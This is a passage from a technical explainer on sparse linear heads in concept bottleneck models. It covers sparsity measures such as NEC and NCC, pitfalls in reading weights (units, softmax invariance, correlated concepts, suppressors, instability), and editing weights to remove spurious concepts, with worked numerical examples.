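The developer then chooses a head from the path, weighing accuracy against the number of nonzero weights. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest head whose accuracy on held-out images was no more than 5% below the best. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which they judged still interpretable. For ImageNet, this meant keeping about 0.7% of the 4.5 million possible weights.

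Oikarinen and colleagues also fitted sparse heads directly to the unnamed features of the original networks, which helps separate the accuracy lost through sparsity from the accuracy lost through using concepts. On ImageNet, the sparse head on unnamed features reached 74.4%, so sparsity accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 percentage points between the original network and the concept model. On Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, the original network reached 48.6%, the sparse head on unnamed features 38.5%, and the concept model 43.7%. A sparse head can therefore be more accurate on named concepts than on a network's unnamed features.

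Thirty weights per class is still a lot to read, and accuracies are hard to compare when every team chooses its own number. Srivastava and colleagues proposed NEC to fix this. For a head with C classes,

NEC = (number of nonzero weights) / C

A head for the 200 bird species with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 nonzero weights, compared with 22,400 in the dense head on 112 concepts. Srivastava and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at an NEC of 5, which they chose so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They report accuracy averaged over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 as well. A low NEC also makes it harder for a head to do well on random concepts.

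To reach a target NEC, they fit heads at 50 regularization strengths and take the one whose NEC is closest. They then delete its smallest weights until its NEC matches the target. NEC is an average across classes, so individual classes can exceed it. In the heads they fit for birds and scenes, most classes had around five nonzero weights and a few had more.

The choice of NEC can change a model's accuracy a great deal:

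| Model | Weights per class | Birds | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | All | 76.7% | 76.1% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 25 to 35 | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 5 on average | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 5 on average | 75.8% | 73.2% |

Going from about 30 weights per class to 5 lowered the older model's accuracy by 21 percentage points on birds and 12 on ImageNet, so an accuracy figure for that model is ambiguous unless the NEC is also given.

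The last row is weak evidence that sparsity barely reduces accuracy, because VLG-CBM's concept labels can reveal the class. Its object detector searches each training image only for concepts assigned to that image's class. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words and found that the model still came close to the original network's accuracy, with only one or two concepts contributing to each class score. When they searched every image for every concept instead, accuracy dropped substantially. A stated NEC makes two heads comparable in size, but it doesn't correct for differences in how their encoders learned the concepts.

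### Showing only the largest weights

A developer could also fit a dense head and show people only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested whether those weights fairly represent the whole head. For each class, they kept the largest weights (ten for ImageNet, five for judging whether a film review is positive), set the rest to zero, and measured accuracy. Then they set the largest weights to zero instead and measured accuracy with the rest.

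| Task and layer | All weights | Largest only | Others only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Guessing is about 50% accurate on the film reviews, so the five largest weights in the dense layer were almost useless alone. Removing them also made hardly any difference. Someone who read only those five would have learned almost nothing about how the model judged reviews. In the sparse layer, five weights accounted for all of the accuracy.

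The dense layer for ten kinds of places did better in this test, reaching 83.6% accuracy with only its ten largest weights. But it also reached 81.2% without them, so they were sufficient but not necessary.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on concept bottleneck models for birds, keeping only the five largest weights for each species. Dropping the rest changed 49% of the predictions of Oikarinen and colleagues' model and 81% of those of Yang and colleagues' model. It changed only 0.1% for VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5, as expected, since most species in that model already have only about five weights. A short list of concepts can be trusted to describe the head only if the developer fitted the head to use that few concepts.

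### Counting concepts image by image

An NEC of 5 limits how much a person has to read for one class, but a softmax probability depends on the scores of all classes. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the concepts that affect the prediction for a single image. A concept counts if its score is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class. Concept scores that are logits or similarities are almost never exactly zero, and 1,000 classes with five weights each can involve thousands of different concepts. In VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5, an average of 3,019 of the 4,300 concepts affected the prediction for each ImageNet image.

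The number of concepts a person needs to read depends on the question. To find out why a head scored gull above hawk, they need only the concepts with nonzero weights for those two classes, about ten at an NEC of 5. To account for the exact probability of gull, they need every concept that has a nonzero weight for any class.

Schrodi and colleagues reduce the number of concepts that affect each prediction by adding a selection step before the head. It subtracts a learned offset from each concept score, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet, the model reached 79.3% accuracy using 42 of 3,000 concepts per image. VLG-CBM reached 78.8% with the same image network, and the network alone reached 80.9%. The selective model's concepts come from patterns in the network's own features, so someone has to name them afterwards.

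The head is still linear in the selected concepts, but the full mapping from concept scores to label no longer is. If a user raises one concept's score before the selection, that concept can push another out of the top k, and the class scores then change by more than the corrected concept's weight predicts. Corrections change the class scores as the weights predict only if the user makes them after the selection.

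A head can also be too sparse. In early experiments, Schrodi and colleagues found that their models relied too much on a single concept. They added dropout, which sets randomly chosen concepts to zero during training. A head that depends on one concept does badly when that concept is missing, so dropout encourages the head to use more concepts. It sometimes improved accuracy too. Even with dropout, one concept was typically enough to account for 95% of the prediction for some ImageNet classes, such as goldfish, harp and jigsaw puzzle. If the encoder gets that concept wrong, the head has little other evidence to use.

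De Santis and colleagues object instead that NEC is too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts, and with a single output for a yes/no task, it limits the model to five. But one class can cover very different images. Photographs of pineapples include peeled fruit and plants in a field, so the class may need many concepts even if each photograph needs only a few.

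Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they rank the contributions by absolute size and count how many it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, usually 95%, then average these counts. In the gull photograph from earlier, the contributions to the gull score were 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1. Their absolute sizes total 2.1, and 95% of that is 1.995. Webbed feet and hooked beak together contribute 2.0, so the count for gull is two. The count is also two for hawk and three for robin, so the average for this photograph is about 2.3, compared with the head's NEC of 3.

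De Santis and colleagues also built a model whose concepts come from the image network's own features, with names from GPT-4.1. With an NCC of 5, its accuracy was 73.7% on birds (76.7% for the original network), 72.2% on ImageNet (76.2%) and 72.8% on a seven-class set of skin-lesion images (79.4%). Raising the NCC improved accuracy, but on birds, random words did about as well as the real concepts at an NCC of 10 or more.

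A head with an NCC of 5 can have far more than five nonzero weights per class, so each explanation is short but the full weight table may be long. NEC is therefore the more useful limit for an auditor who has to approve the table, and NCC is more useful for a doctor who reviews one case at a time. Both take little compute, so a developer can report them alongside accuracy.

### What people can do with a linear head

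These measures count weights and concepts, but only experiments with people can show whether smaller numbers help. Wong and colleagues showed online annotators five features that the last layer used for a class, without naming the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that activates it strongly, along with its importance from 0 to 100. The annotators then chose which of three photographs best matched the class. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class, whether or not the photograph belonged to it.

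The annotators were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one; guessing would give 33%. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, and five features are a much larger share of 39 than of 2,048, which probably explains some of the difference. This is still an advantage of sparse layers, since people can look at only so many features. But the annotators were matching pictures, so the result doesn't show how well people read a table of named concepts.

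Schrodi and colleagues asked ten volunteers with machine learning backgrounds to compare explanations from their selective model with those from Oikarinen and colleagues' model, on 200 ImageNet images in total. They preferred the selective model in roughly 65% to 70% of cases and the other in about 15%. The volunteers saw each model's top five concepts, with descriptions and example images, but not how much each concept contributed. The study therefore measures which lists of concepts people find easier to follow, and gives little evidence about whether they could use the weights.

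*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested people on linear models with named inputs. Participants estimated apartment prices using a model that took either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights did not help people follow the model when it was right to do so, and it made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload. A developer who relies on users to catch a concept model's mistakes should therefore test whether they do, because users who can predict the head's output may still miss its errors.

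## Reading the weights: what they say about a concept's relevance

Someone who wants to know how relevant a concept is to a class can't simply look up its weight, even in a head with only five weights per class. The weight also depends on the units of the concept score, on the weights of the other classes, and on which other concepts are in the list. Five checks prevent the most common mistakes:

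1. Check the units. Otherwise a concept may look important only because its scores are small numbers.
2. Compare classes. Otherwise a weight of zero looks like irrelevance.
3. Compute contributions for real cases. Otherwise it is easy to confuse what a concept could do with what it did.
4. Check correlated concepts. Otherwise a concept that duplicates or corrects another one seems to have an effect of its own.
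5. Refit the head. Otherwise an accident of the training sample looks like a finding.

### Units

A weight is the change in class score per unit of concept score, and the unit can be arbitrary. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) turns a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. For each concept, the method collects images with and without it and finds the boundary that best separates the two groups in the network's feature space. The concept's vector is perpendicular to this boundary. An image's concept score is the dot product of its features with the vector, divided by the vector's squared length. If the vector were twice as long, every score would be half as large, and the head would need twice the weight to make the same predictions, even though the concept would matter no more for the label.

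To put concepts on a common scale, multiply the size of each weight by the standard deviation of the concept's scores:

spread of contributions = |w_kj| × s_j

The absolute value of a concept's weight times the standard deviation of its scores is how much the concept's contribution typically varies from one image to the next. It is also the size the weight would have if the scores were standardised.

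Suppose a bird head has a weight of 4 on "has a beak" and 0.5 on "hooked beak". Nearly every bird photograph scores close to 1 on "has a beak", with a standard deviation of 0.005, so that concept's contribution to the class score has a standard deviation of 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. Scores on "hooked beak" have a standard deviation of 0.3, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.15, over seven times as large despite the smaller weight. "Has a beak" adds about 4 to the class score for nearly every bird, just as a larger bias would. If its concept score never varied, the training data couldn't determine its weight, because changing the bias could cancel any change in the weight.

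The spread depends on the images as well as the head. In a collection of seabirds, nearly every photograph shows webbed feet, so the spread for that concept is small. If someone uses the model on inland birds, the same weight may determine many predictions. The standard deviation should therefore be calculated on images like those the model will be used on.

### Classes

Adding the same number a to one concept's weight in every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Every class score changes by a × c_j, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010), which describes the glmnet package, points out that the data therefore can't determine the weights of a softmax head without some further condition.

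In the gull, hawk and robin head from earlier, the weights on webbed feet were 2, −1.5 and −1. Here are four versions of that column:

| Version | Gull | Hawk | Robin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Add 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Subtract the mean (−0.17) | 2.17 | −1.33 | −0.83 |
| Subtract the median (−1) | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

All four rows give the same probabilities for every photograph. Webbed feet appear to count against hawk in the first row, but in the second they appear not to matter to hawk and to count slightly in favor of robin. The differences between the classes' weights are the same in every row: 3.5 between gull and hawk, 3 between gull and robin, and 0.5 between robin and hawk. These differences are reliable because they determine how much webbed feet change the odds between two classes.

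When the developer fits the head with a penalty, the penalty determines which version results. A ridge penalty, which uses only the squared term of the elastic net, centers the column on its mean, because the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. A lasso penalty, which uses only the absolute-value term, centers it on its median, which minimizes the sum of absolute distances. Friedman and colleagues prove that a mixture of the two centers the column somewhere between the mean and the median. With the usual mixture for concept bottleneck models, an α of 0.99, the optimum for this column is exactly the median, so a fit that has the same differences between classes will give the last row.

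Robin has a weight of zero in the last row, but its probability rose from 5% to 20% when the birder corrected webbed feet from 0.9 to 0. If the last row is used as the column, the same correction leaves robin's class score at −0.1, and its probability still quadruples because the gull's score falls by 2.7.

A concept with a zero weight for a class in a sparse softmax head can still be relevant to that class. The zero means only that the concept doesn't help separate the class from other classes with a zero weight. In a head for 200 species and 112 concepts with an NEC of 5, an average concept has nonzero weights for about nine species. It helps separate the other 191 from those nine, but not from one another.

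Contributions to a single class score have the same ambiguity. Webbed feet contribute 1.8 to the gull score with the original column and 2.7 with the last one. Comparing two named classes avoids the problem, because the contribution to the gull's lead over the hawk is 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15 in every version. For a dense head, subtracting the mean from each column before publishing the table also helps, because each weight then describes how a class differs from the average class.

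The problem doesn't arise in a head with a single output, such as a linear head for the x-ray grade, or in one that makes a separate yes/no prediction for each class. In those heads, adding a number to a weight changes the predictions.

### Contributions in real cases

A doctor who wants to know why a model flagged a particular lesion needs each concept's contribution (its weight times its score), because a concept with a large weight adds almost nothing when its score is near zero.

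Negative weights need particular care. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a head that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant from eight concepts that dermatologists use. In one measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, it scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The concepts with the largest weights for each answer were:

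| Evidence for malignant | Evidence for benign |
| --- | --- |
| Blue-whitish veil | Typical pigment network |
| Atypical pigment network | Regular streaks |
| Irregular streaks | Regular dots and globules |

These directions agree with medical knowledge. Dermatologists treat a blue-whitish veil as a sign of melanoma, and irregular patterns as more worrying than regular ones. The agreement is a useful check that the head hasn't learned something absurd, but it covers only the direction of six effects, not their size.

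With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so we can also describe a typical pigment network as having a negative weight for "malignant". Suppose this weight is −1.5 and the concept score is 1 when the network is present and 0 when it is absent. If half of the training lesions have a typical network, its absence adds 0.75 to the malignant score relative to the average lesion, and an explanation might list this absence as "NOT typical pigment network".

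This line can describe two different lesions, one with an atypical network, which is itself a warning sign, and one with no pigment network at all. The contribution from the typical network is the same for both, so a doctor has to look at the score for "atypical pigment network" to tell them apart.

The scores in the actual model are harder to read than 1 and 0 because they are the projections described above, which can take any value. The formula uses the direction of the boundary between images with and without the concept, but not its position, so a score of 0 doesn't mark the point where a concept goes from absent to present, and a negative score doesn't prove that the concept is absent. It is safer to compare each score with the average, or with the scores of example images that clearly do and don't show the concept.

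### Correlated concepts

For duplicate concepts such as "orange bill" and "orange beak", only the total weight affects the predictions, so these three pairs of weights are equivalent:

| Weights on bill and beak | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 8 | 34 |

A reader would conclude from the first pair that an orange beak is irrelevant, and from the third that it counts against the class. No amount of data can show which pair is right, so the choice depends on the penalty.

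Ridge chooses (1, 1). Friedman and colleagues note that with k identical concepts, ridge gives each 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. If the list contained ten phrases for an orange bill, each would have a weight of about 0.2, and a reader looking for large weights might miss all of them. Lasso rules out (5, −3) but penalizes the other two pairs equally. When concepts are nearly but not exactly identical, lasso tends to keep one and set the rest to zero, which makes the rest look irrelevant. An elastic net with an α just below 1 behaves much like lasso, except when concepts are exact duplicates.

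Lasso can also set weights to zero because there are too few training examples. Friedman and colleagues fitted models to a leukaemia dataset with 3,571 genes and 72 patients. On that dataset, lasso can give nonzero weights to at most 72 genes, however many are relevant, while ridge gives every gene a nonzero weight. The same limit applies to lasso on a small medical dataset with a long concept list.

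Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but many related concepts belong in the list. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of "black", which implies "dark color". One can find such groups by computing the correlation between every pair of concept scores on the training images and grouping the strongly correlated concepts. The data usually determine a group's total weight, in standardised units, much more precisely than the weight of any one member. For bill and beak, the total is 2 in all three rows.

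Correlation can even reverse the sign of a weight. For a linear regression with two standardised inputs, *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the weight of the second input as

(r_y2 − r_12 × r_y1) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the two inputs with the outcome, and r_12 is their correlation with each other. If these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the weight is (0.2 − 0.3) / 0.64, or about −0.16. The second input tends to be higher when the outcome is higher, yet its weight is negative, because the first input already accounts for more than the whole of that association. A softmax head has no such simple formula, but the same reversal happens there. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that the concept is rare in the class.

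### Concepts that cancel noise

If r_y2 is zero in this formula, the second input is uncorrelated with the outcome, but its weight is still nonzero as long as the other two correlations are nonzero. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain this with measurements of brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second sensor had picked up the signal. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

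In their second example, the best weights are 1 for the first sensor and 2 for the second, although the second has no information about the class. The first sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second alone has 0.04, and the weighted sum has 0.92. The second sensor's weight is larger partly because of the units. Its readings vary much less, so the spread of its contributions is about 0.77, compared with 1.81 for the first. Adjusting for units ranks the first sensor higher, but the uninformative sensor still has a substantial weight.

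Lighting and weather can act as suppressors in image classification, according to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose warm evening light makes birds look yellower. The encoder's score for "yellow belly" is 0.6 if the belly really is yellow, plus 0.4 if the light is warm. The list also includes the concept "warm light", with a score of 0 or 1, and the light is unrelated to the species. For goldfinch, the head has a weight of 5 on "yellow belly" and −2 on "warm light":

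| Belly really yellow? | Warm light? | Contribution of belly | Contribution of light | Class score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The class score depends only on the real color of the belly, as it should. But someone who reads the −2 will think that the model gives goldfinches a lower score in the evening. The contributions are misleading in the same way, since −2 appears in the explanation of every evening photograph.

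Correcting only one concept score can also produce the wrong class score. If a user changes "warm light" from 1 to 0 in the last row and leaves the belly score alone, the class score rises to 5. Photographing the same bird at noon would have changed both concept scores and left the class score at 3. The weight gives the correct effect of editing one score, but in real photographs a change in light always changes both.

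An auditor may find that a hiring model has a large weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or removing the influence of sex from another input, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that the weight alone doesn't show which. The paper adds that sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because a sparse head can keep a suppressor among its few concepts.

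Haufe and colleagues propose looking at a second set of numbers, which they call the activation pattern. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the output, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In their second example, the variance of the first sensor is 3.27, the variance of the second is 0.15, and the covariance between them is −0.30. With weights of 1 and 2, the covariances with the output are

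first sensor: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

second sensor: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern correctly shows that only the first sensor has information about the class. For goldfinches, the covariance between "warm light" and the class score is zero too, because the class score doesn't vary with the light.

For a softmax head, it makes sense to calculate these covariances with the difference between two class scores, which doesn't depend on the version of the column. The pattern describes which concepts tend to be present when the head favors a class, so it complements the weights but can't replace them as a description of what the head does with each score. A concept with a weight of zero can have a large value in the pattern because it is correlated with a concept the head uses. A concept with a large weight and almost no covariance with the output is probably a suppressor.

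### Refitting

Correlated concepts also make weights unstable. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in physics datasets in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. One dataset described 21,263 superconducting materials using 81 features, including ten closely related summaries of each of eight physical quantities. For atomic mass, for example, these included several kinds of average. The weights of their linear models could change a lot from one training sample to another, and similar features could get large weights with opposite signs.

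They argue that weights need to meet two conditions before anyone interprets them. The weights should stay about the same when someone fits the model to a new sample from the same source, and similar features should have weights with the same sign and comparable sizes.

The weights of two strongly correlated concepts are unstable because few images show one concept without the other, so the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them. Suppose the concepts' standardised scores have a correlation of 0.98. The data then have a variance of 1.98 in the direction where both scores rise together, and 0.02 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the estimated weights in each direction is inversely proportional to these numbers. The standard error of the difference between the weights is therefore √(1.98 /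 0.02) ≈ 10 times that of their sum.

Measuring accuracy does not reveal this, because the different divisions of weight predict almost equally well. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) notes that correlated features are rarely a major concern when the goal is accurate prediction, but become a problem when people interpret weights as importance.

A developer can test for instability by refitting the head on resampled data. With a frozen encoder, this takes little computing:

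1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the saved table of concept scores, picking images at random and allowing repeats.
2. Fit the head again with the same penalty.
3. Repeat both steps, perhaps 20 times.
4. For each weight, record its range, its sign and how often it is zero.
5. Do the same for the total weight of each group of correlated concepts.

Three refits of a head with strongly correlated "orange bill" and "orange beak" scores might give these weights:

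| Refit | Orange bill | Orange beak | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Second | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Together, the three refits support only the conclusion that an orange bill or beak raises the class score by about 2. Someone who saw only the first refit would report that the model uses the bill and ignores the beak.

The strength of the penalty also needs testing. Sharma and colleagues found that ridge reduces the instability, but the pattern of weights can still change considerably with the penalty's strength while accuracy stays nearly the same. The strength that gives the best predictions may therefore not be the best one for interpretation. Friedman and colleagues describe the common rule of choosing the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. When reading weights, it helps to compare several heads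 whose error is within that range, since the data barely distinguish them, and to trust only what they have in common.

Developers often choose the strength by cross-validation, which splits the data at random into several parts and tests on each in turn. The chosen strength can therefore depend on the split. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* recommends repeating the cross-validation with different splits, for example 100 times, and using the median of the chosen strengths.

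Refitting on the same saved scores tests only the head. Retraining the encoder from a different random start also changes the scores, and the weights may change with them. Anyone who wants to make claims about the task, rather than about one particular model, should run this stricter test.

Stable weights can still be misleading. A suppressor gets a similar weight in every refit because the noise it cancels is present in every sample. Two similar concepts can also have stable weights with opposite signs, either because one corrects the other or because together they approximate a curve that a straight line fits badly. Sharma and colleagues note that opposite signs can persist in large datasets even when the model predicts well on new data. Refitting identifies weights that shouldn't be interpreted individually, but the weights that pass still need the correlation check.

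### Use by the model and causes in the world

Even a weight that passes every check describes only how the model uses a concept, not the concept's effect in the world. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the weights in their models may not reflect causal effects. They trained heads to recognise objects that often appear in the same surroundings. The five concepts with the largest weights included "dining table" for "cup" and "mouse" for "keyboard". A dining table is useful evidence that a cup is present, but it doesn't cause the cup to be there.

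In the arthritis example from Koh and colleagues, where swelling accompanies the disease without causing it, suppose that a linear head gives swelling a weight of 0.4 in its estimate of the grade. Three actions then have different results:

- A doctor notices that the model missed some swelling and changes its score from 0 to 1. The estimated grade rises by 0.4 and will usually be more accurate.
- A patient takes a drug that removes the swelling before the examination. The encoder now gives swelling a score of 0, and the estimated grade falls by 0.4. The arthritis is as bad as before, so the estimate has probably become less accurate.
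- A hospital reads the weight as a reason to treat arthritis by reducing swelling. The estimated grades improve and the patients' arthritis does not.

The weight of 0.4 correctly predicts the change in the model's output in all three cases. Koh and colleagues see it as an advantage that the concepts don't have to be causes. A model that used only causes would ignore symptoms, which are often the best evidence a doctor has.

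The same applies to using a head to find what would change a prediction. The smallest set of corrections that turns "severe" into "mild" may include symptoms or suppressors, and changing those in the patient wouldn't cure the disease. To decide which concepts are worth treating, a doctor needs evidence from outside the model, such as a clinical trial.

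## Finding and removing reliance on a wrong concept

If a head gives weight to a concept that shouldn't affect the prediction, a person can edit the weight, and the change applies to every image. An intervention corrects one concept score for one image and leaves the model unchanged.

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example from their ImageNet model, which misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a standardised score of 2.70. Setting the score to 0 changed the answer to "strainer". The weight was reasonable, since a hat is good evidence for a bonnet, so intervening on the score was the right repair. However, the encoder may well score "a hat" too highly for the next strainer too.

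In another image, the highest concept scores looked right, but the model predicted "shopping basket" instead of "hamper". This error came from the weights, and editing them could also correct predictions for similar images. Editing the head can't fix a wrong concept score, a missing concept or a wrong label in the dataset.

### Identity words in a toxicity classifier

Wong and colleagues fitted sparse heads to two language models that flag toxic comments. Other researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and had trained its successor, Debiased-BERT, to avoid this.

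The features in these models have no names, so Wong and colleagues drew a word cloud of the words that activate each one. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that count toward "toxic". Debiased-BERT's training reversed this bias instead of removing it. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that count toward "not toxic".

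To confirm this, the team added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that Debiased-BERT with the sparse head had classified correctly. This changed the prediction to "not toxic" for 74.4% of the sentences. One sentence's toxicity score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5. The original Debiased-BERT, with its dense head, classified 62.2% of the same altered sentences as not toxic, although its word clouds had not revealed the problem.

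The word clouds only suggested which words might matter, and altering the sentences showed that those words affected predictions. A suspicious weight on a named concept should be tested in the same way.

### Pruning a weight

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether editing weights improves a model, using faults they had planted themselves. They took photographs from MetaShift, a collection sorted by what else appears in each picture. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables did not. A head trained on these photographs can learn to use "dog" as evidence for "table". The team built ten such scenarios, each with five classes, and compared three remedies:

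- **Prune** sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.
- **Prune and normalize** also enlarges the remaining positive weights for "table" until they add up to the original total.
- **Fine-tune** trains the model further on photographs like those in the test. It serves as a reference for what is possible with data that an editor usually lacks.

The second remedy multiplies each remaining weight by

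1 + (sum of pruned weights) / (sum of remaining weights)

Suppose the positive weights for "table" are 3 on "dog", 1.5 on "wood" and 0.5 on "chair". Pruning "dog" leaves a total of 2, so we multiply the remaining weights by 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, which gives 3.75 on "wood" and 1.25 on "chair". Without this rescaling, "table" would tend to score too low against classes that had kept all their weights.

Average accuracy was 65.6% before editing, 68.6% after pruning, 75.0% after pruning and normalizing, and 85.9% after fine-tuning. Pruning and normalizing therefore achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning without using any images. Pruning alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten scenarios, while pruning and normalizing raised it in eight and left it unchanged in two.

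### Thirty people edit a model

In these tests, the experimenters knew which concept to remove. They then asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to find the faults in nine new scenarios. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard contained a cat, and in another, every car stood in snow.

For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five class names and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They chose which concepts to remove without knowing the planted fault or how their choices affected accuracy. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

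| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
| --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% |
| Remove as many concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Remove the volunteers' choices | 71.9% |
| Remove the concepts that most improve test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Fine-tune on images like those in the test | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across scenarios, and eight improved it in every scenario. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52% to 79%, but accuracy on paintings, which had all appeared with lamps in training, rose only from 58% to 61%.

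An edit that favors one class could harm the others, but the harm was small in a scenario where beds had appeared with dogs. Accuracy on beds rose from 72% to 83%, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 86.0% to 87.8%. The improvement on beds alone would have raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 1.8.

The instructions told the volunteers which class to inspect and asked them to remove concepts that might harm the model in the real world, so the study shows that people can pick irrelevant concepts out of a short list, but not that they would notice a fault unprompted. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who could see a model's weights were worse at catching its bad mistakes.

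### Adjusting weights in a large model

Oikarinen and colleagues edited their ImageNet model by hand, without planting any faults in it. For the hamper image, they looked for a concept that scored high in the image, mattered for hampers and would affect few other predictions. They chose "made of rope or string", since hampers are more often woven.

They then raised the concept's weight for "hamper" by Δw and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount. If the concept's score is c_j, this shifts the gap between the two class scores by 2 × Δw × c_j. To turn the wrong class's lead of Δa into a lead of b for the right class, the change must be

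Δw = (Δa + b) / (2 c_j)

For example, if the lead is 1.2, the concept score is 4 and the desired margin is 0.4, then Δw is 1.6 / 8 = 0.2. Choosing an image with a high concept score keeps the edit small. The edit hardly changes the outputs for images with an average score on the concept, because their standardised score is close to 0.

Five such edits changed ten of the head's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. On the 500 images of the ten affected classes, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. The team kept edits that had helped on these same images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. The team advises checking every edit on validation data, because its effect on other images is hard to predict.

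### Why a zero may not remove the reliance

Setting a concept's weight to zero removes its own contribution, but correlated concepts can still carry the same information. If a head has weights of 1 on both "orange bill" and "orange beak", pruning "orange bill" removes only half of the effect. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) shows how strong such correlations can be in CLIP scores. In its photographs of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, and a cat gets a high score for "tail" even when only its face is visible. Removing "beach" from a bird classifier will therefore probably leave much of the same signal in "sea" and "harbor".

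The other weights also depended on the removed concept during fitting. In the goldfinch example, the head had a weight of 5 on "yellow belly" and −2 on "warm light", and the second weight cancelled the effect of evening light on the "yellow belly" score. If someone deleted "warm light" because lighting has nothing to do with the species, every evening photograph would score 2 points higher for goldfinch, so the edit would create the dependence on lighting it was meant to remove.

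Pruning can also shift a class score for all images. If concept j has average score m_j, removing it changes the average score of class k by −w_kj × m_j. An editor can prevent this by adding w_kj × m_j to the class's bias. With standardised concept scores, m_j is zero and no correction is needed.

In a softmax head, a concept's effect on one class also depends on its weights for the other classes. If "dog" has a weight of 0 for "table" and −1 for "bed", a dog in the picture still favors "table" over "bed". To stop a concept from affecting any comparison between classes, an editor has to give it the same weight in every class, most simply zero. This is too drastic if the concept is legitimate evidence for some classes.

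### Removal followed by retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tests what happens when people remove concepts and the developer then refits the head. One of its datasets is Waterbirds, which places waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water, so a model can label most of them correctly from the background alone. The usual measure of reliance on the background is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

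Six computer science students marked concepts that seemed irrelevant in heads built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method. Enouen and Galhotra removed those concepts for both classes and then compared several ways to continue. Their own method, CBDebug, has three steps:

1. **Label.** Save every training image's scores on the removed concepts. They show roughly which images have which background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
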